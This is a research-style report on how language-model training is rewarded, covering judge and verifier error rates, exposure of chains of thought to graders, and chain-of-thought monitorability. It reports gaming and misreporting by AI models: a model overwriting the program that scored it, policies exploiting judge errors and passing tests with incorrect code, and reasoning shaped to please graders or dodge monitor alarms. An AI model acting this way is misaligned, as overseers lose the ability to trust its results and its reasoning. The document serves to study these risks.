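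Developers have also returned to using judges in mathematics, for proofs that a program can't check by comparing final answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier on experts' scores for proofs and used the verifier's scores as a reward for a proof-writing model. It trained another model to check whether the faults that the verifier reported were real, because the verifier could otherwise give the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist. As the proof-writing model improved, DeepSeek used more computation to label new proofs and retrained the verifier on them. DeepSeek had wanted to avoid this kind of upkeep with R1, but accepted it for proofs because simpler rewards were insufficient.

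### Error rates behind the reports

Technical reports usually name a model's evaluators without giving their error rates. Gupta and Joshi collected audits that fill some of this gap. Rule-based checkers of math answers are almost always right when they pass a response, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct responses, often because a correct answer can take many forms. The Qwen team gave the same reason for using a judge that is given a reference answer. Such a judge can accept an answer that a strict rule would reject.

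A judge reduces that problem but introduces others. On one set of math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's index J, the pass rate of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, is therefore 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model. If the errors were random, both evaluators would improve a policy, though the model would do so more slowly. But some judges also approve a response that is just a colon, and a policy can learn to trigger that error. Using several judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, the votes of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

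A policy can exploit a reward that its developer describes as rule-based. Tests of code, for example, err mostly by passing bad work. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an attacker that made repeated attempts found an incorrect code change that passed the tests. An agent may also be able to alter its own evaluator. In one experiment, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that scored it. It did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of problems.

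These audits mostly use fixed sets of responses, and an evaluator can become less accurate as the policy improves. One verifier without a reference answer went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. Better models make more convincing mistakes, which supports Moonshot's and DeepSeek's decisions to keep training their judges.

The four technical reports describe rewards for finished responses or finished agent attempts, not for text the policy is still writing. Moonshot handled very long attempts by pausing the unfinished ones, updating the policy on those that had finished, and resuming the rest in the next round. Each attempt still received a reward based on its actual result, though different versions of the policy might have written its beginning and end.

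### Hiding written reasoning from graders

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so developers have to decide whether the evaluator should see it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. The guidelines recommend that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI presented the guidelines as current best practices that it expects to revise, so earlier training runs may not all have followed them.

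Rewarding a model's reasoning could teach it to write what graders want to see, which would make the reasoning a less reliable record of why the model acts as it does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning is useful to monitors because it may contain information that training discourages in the visible answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model judged only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but its safety reward model judged the reasoning as well. DeepSeek added a third reward based on how much of the reasoning was in the intended language, because R1-Zero had tended to mix languages. This reward made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept a reward for consistent language.

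A developer may also expose reasoning to its graders by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* draws on disclosures by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. During the training of Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier error had exposed reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. A stated policy of hiding reasoning from graders is therefore weak evidence that it was hidden, unless the developer also checks what the graders receive. The exposure alone doesn't show how much the rewards depended on the reasoning or whether the models changed as a result.

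Hiding the reasoning doesn't isolate it from training, because a reward for the final answer still reinforces every token that led to it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* had earlier found that reinforcement learning at the scales then in use did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability, which the paper defined as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behavior, such as deception.

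OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), dated November 10, was less reassuring. It examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase that control. OpenAI called both measures imperfect, but concluded that more capable models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier study, which measured monitoring itself rather than abilities that could undermine it. On November 18, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI evaluates monitorability both during training and before release.

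### Reasoning and early scores

Most of a reasoning model's unfinished response is usually reasoning, which OpenAI's guidelines keep from graders. An evaluator that rewards text as the model writes it would therefore conflict with those guidelines. Process reward models would too, even when they score the steps after the response ends, because they still read and reward the reasoning. A developer that follows the guidelines could still reward an agent's visible actions before it finishes its task, such as the commands it runs or the files it changes.

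PPO's critic is a less obvious case, because it takes the reasoning as input but learns to predict a final reward that may depend only on the answer. If the algorithm uses these predictions only as a baseline, they create no new incentive to make the reasoning look good. If it uses them for more than that, errors in the predictions can favor one style of reasoning over another.

At least one way of rewarding reasoning appears to make it more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, December 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. The reward uses no human labels and no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor.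 It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. These research tests don't establish that the method would work in a developer's full training process, but they suggest that the effect of scoring reasoning depends on what the score rewards.

The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's guidelines recommend monitoring attempts live for misaligned actions, with a system that can alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm. A monitor can read the reasoning for this purpose without affecting the reward. But if the developer scores a stopped attempt as a failure, the alarm becomes a negative reward, and the policy can gain by avoiding the alarm instead of the misbehavior. Leaving stopped attempts out of training weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because misbehavior that the monitor misses can still earn a reward.
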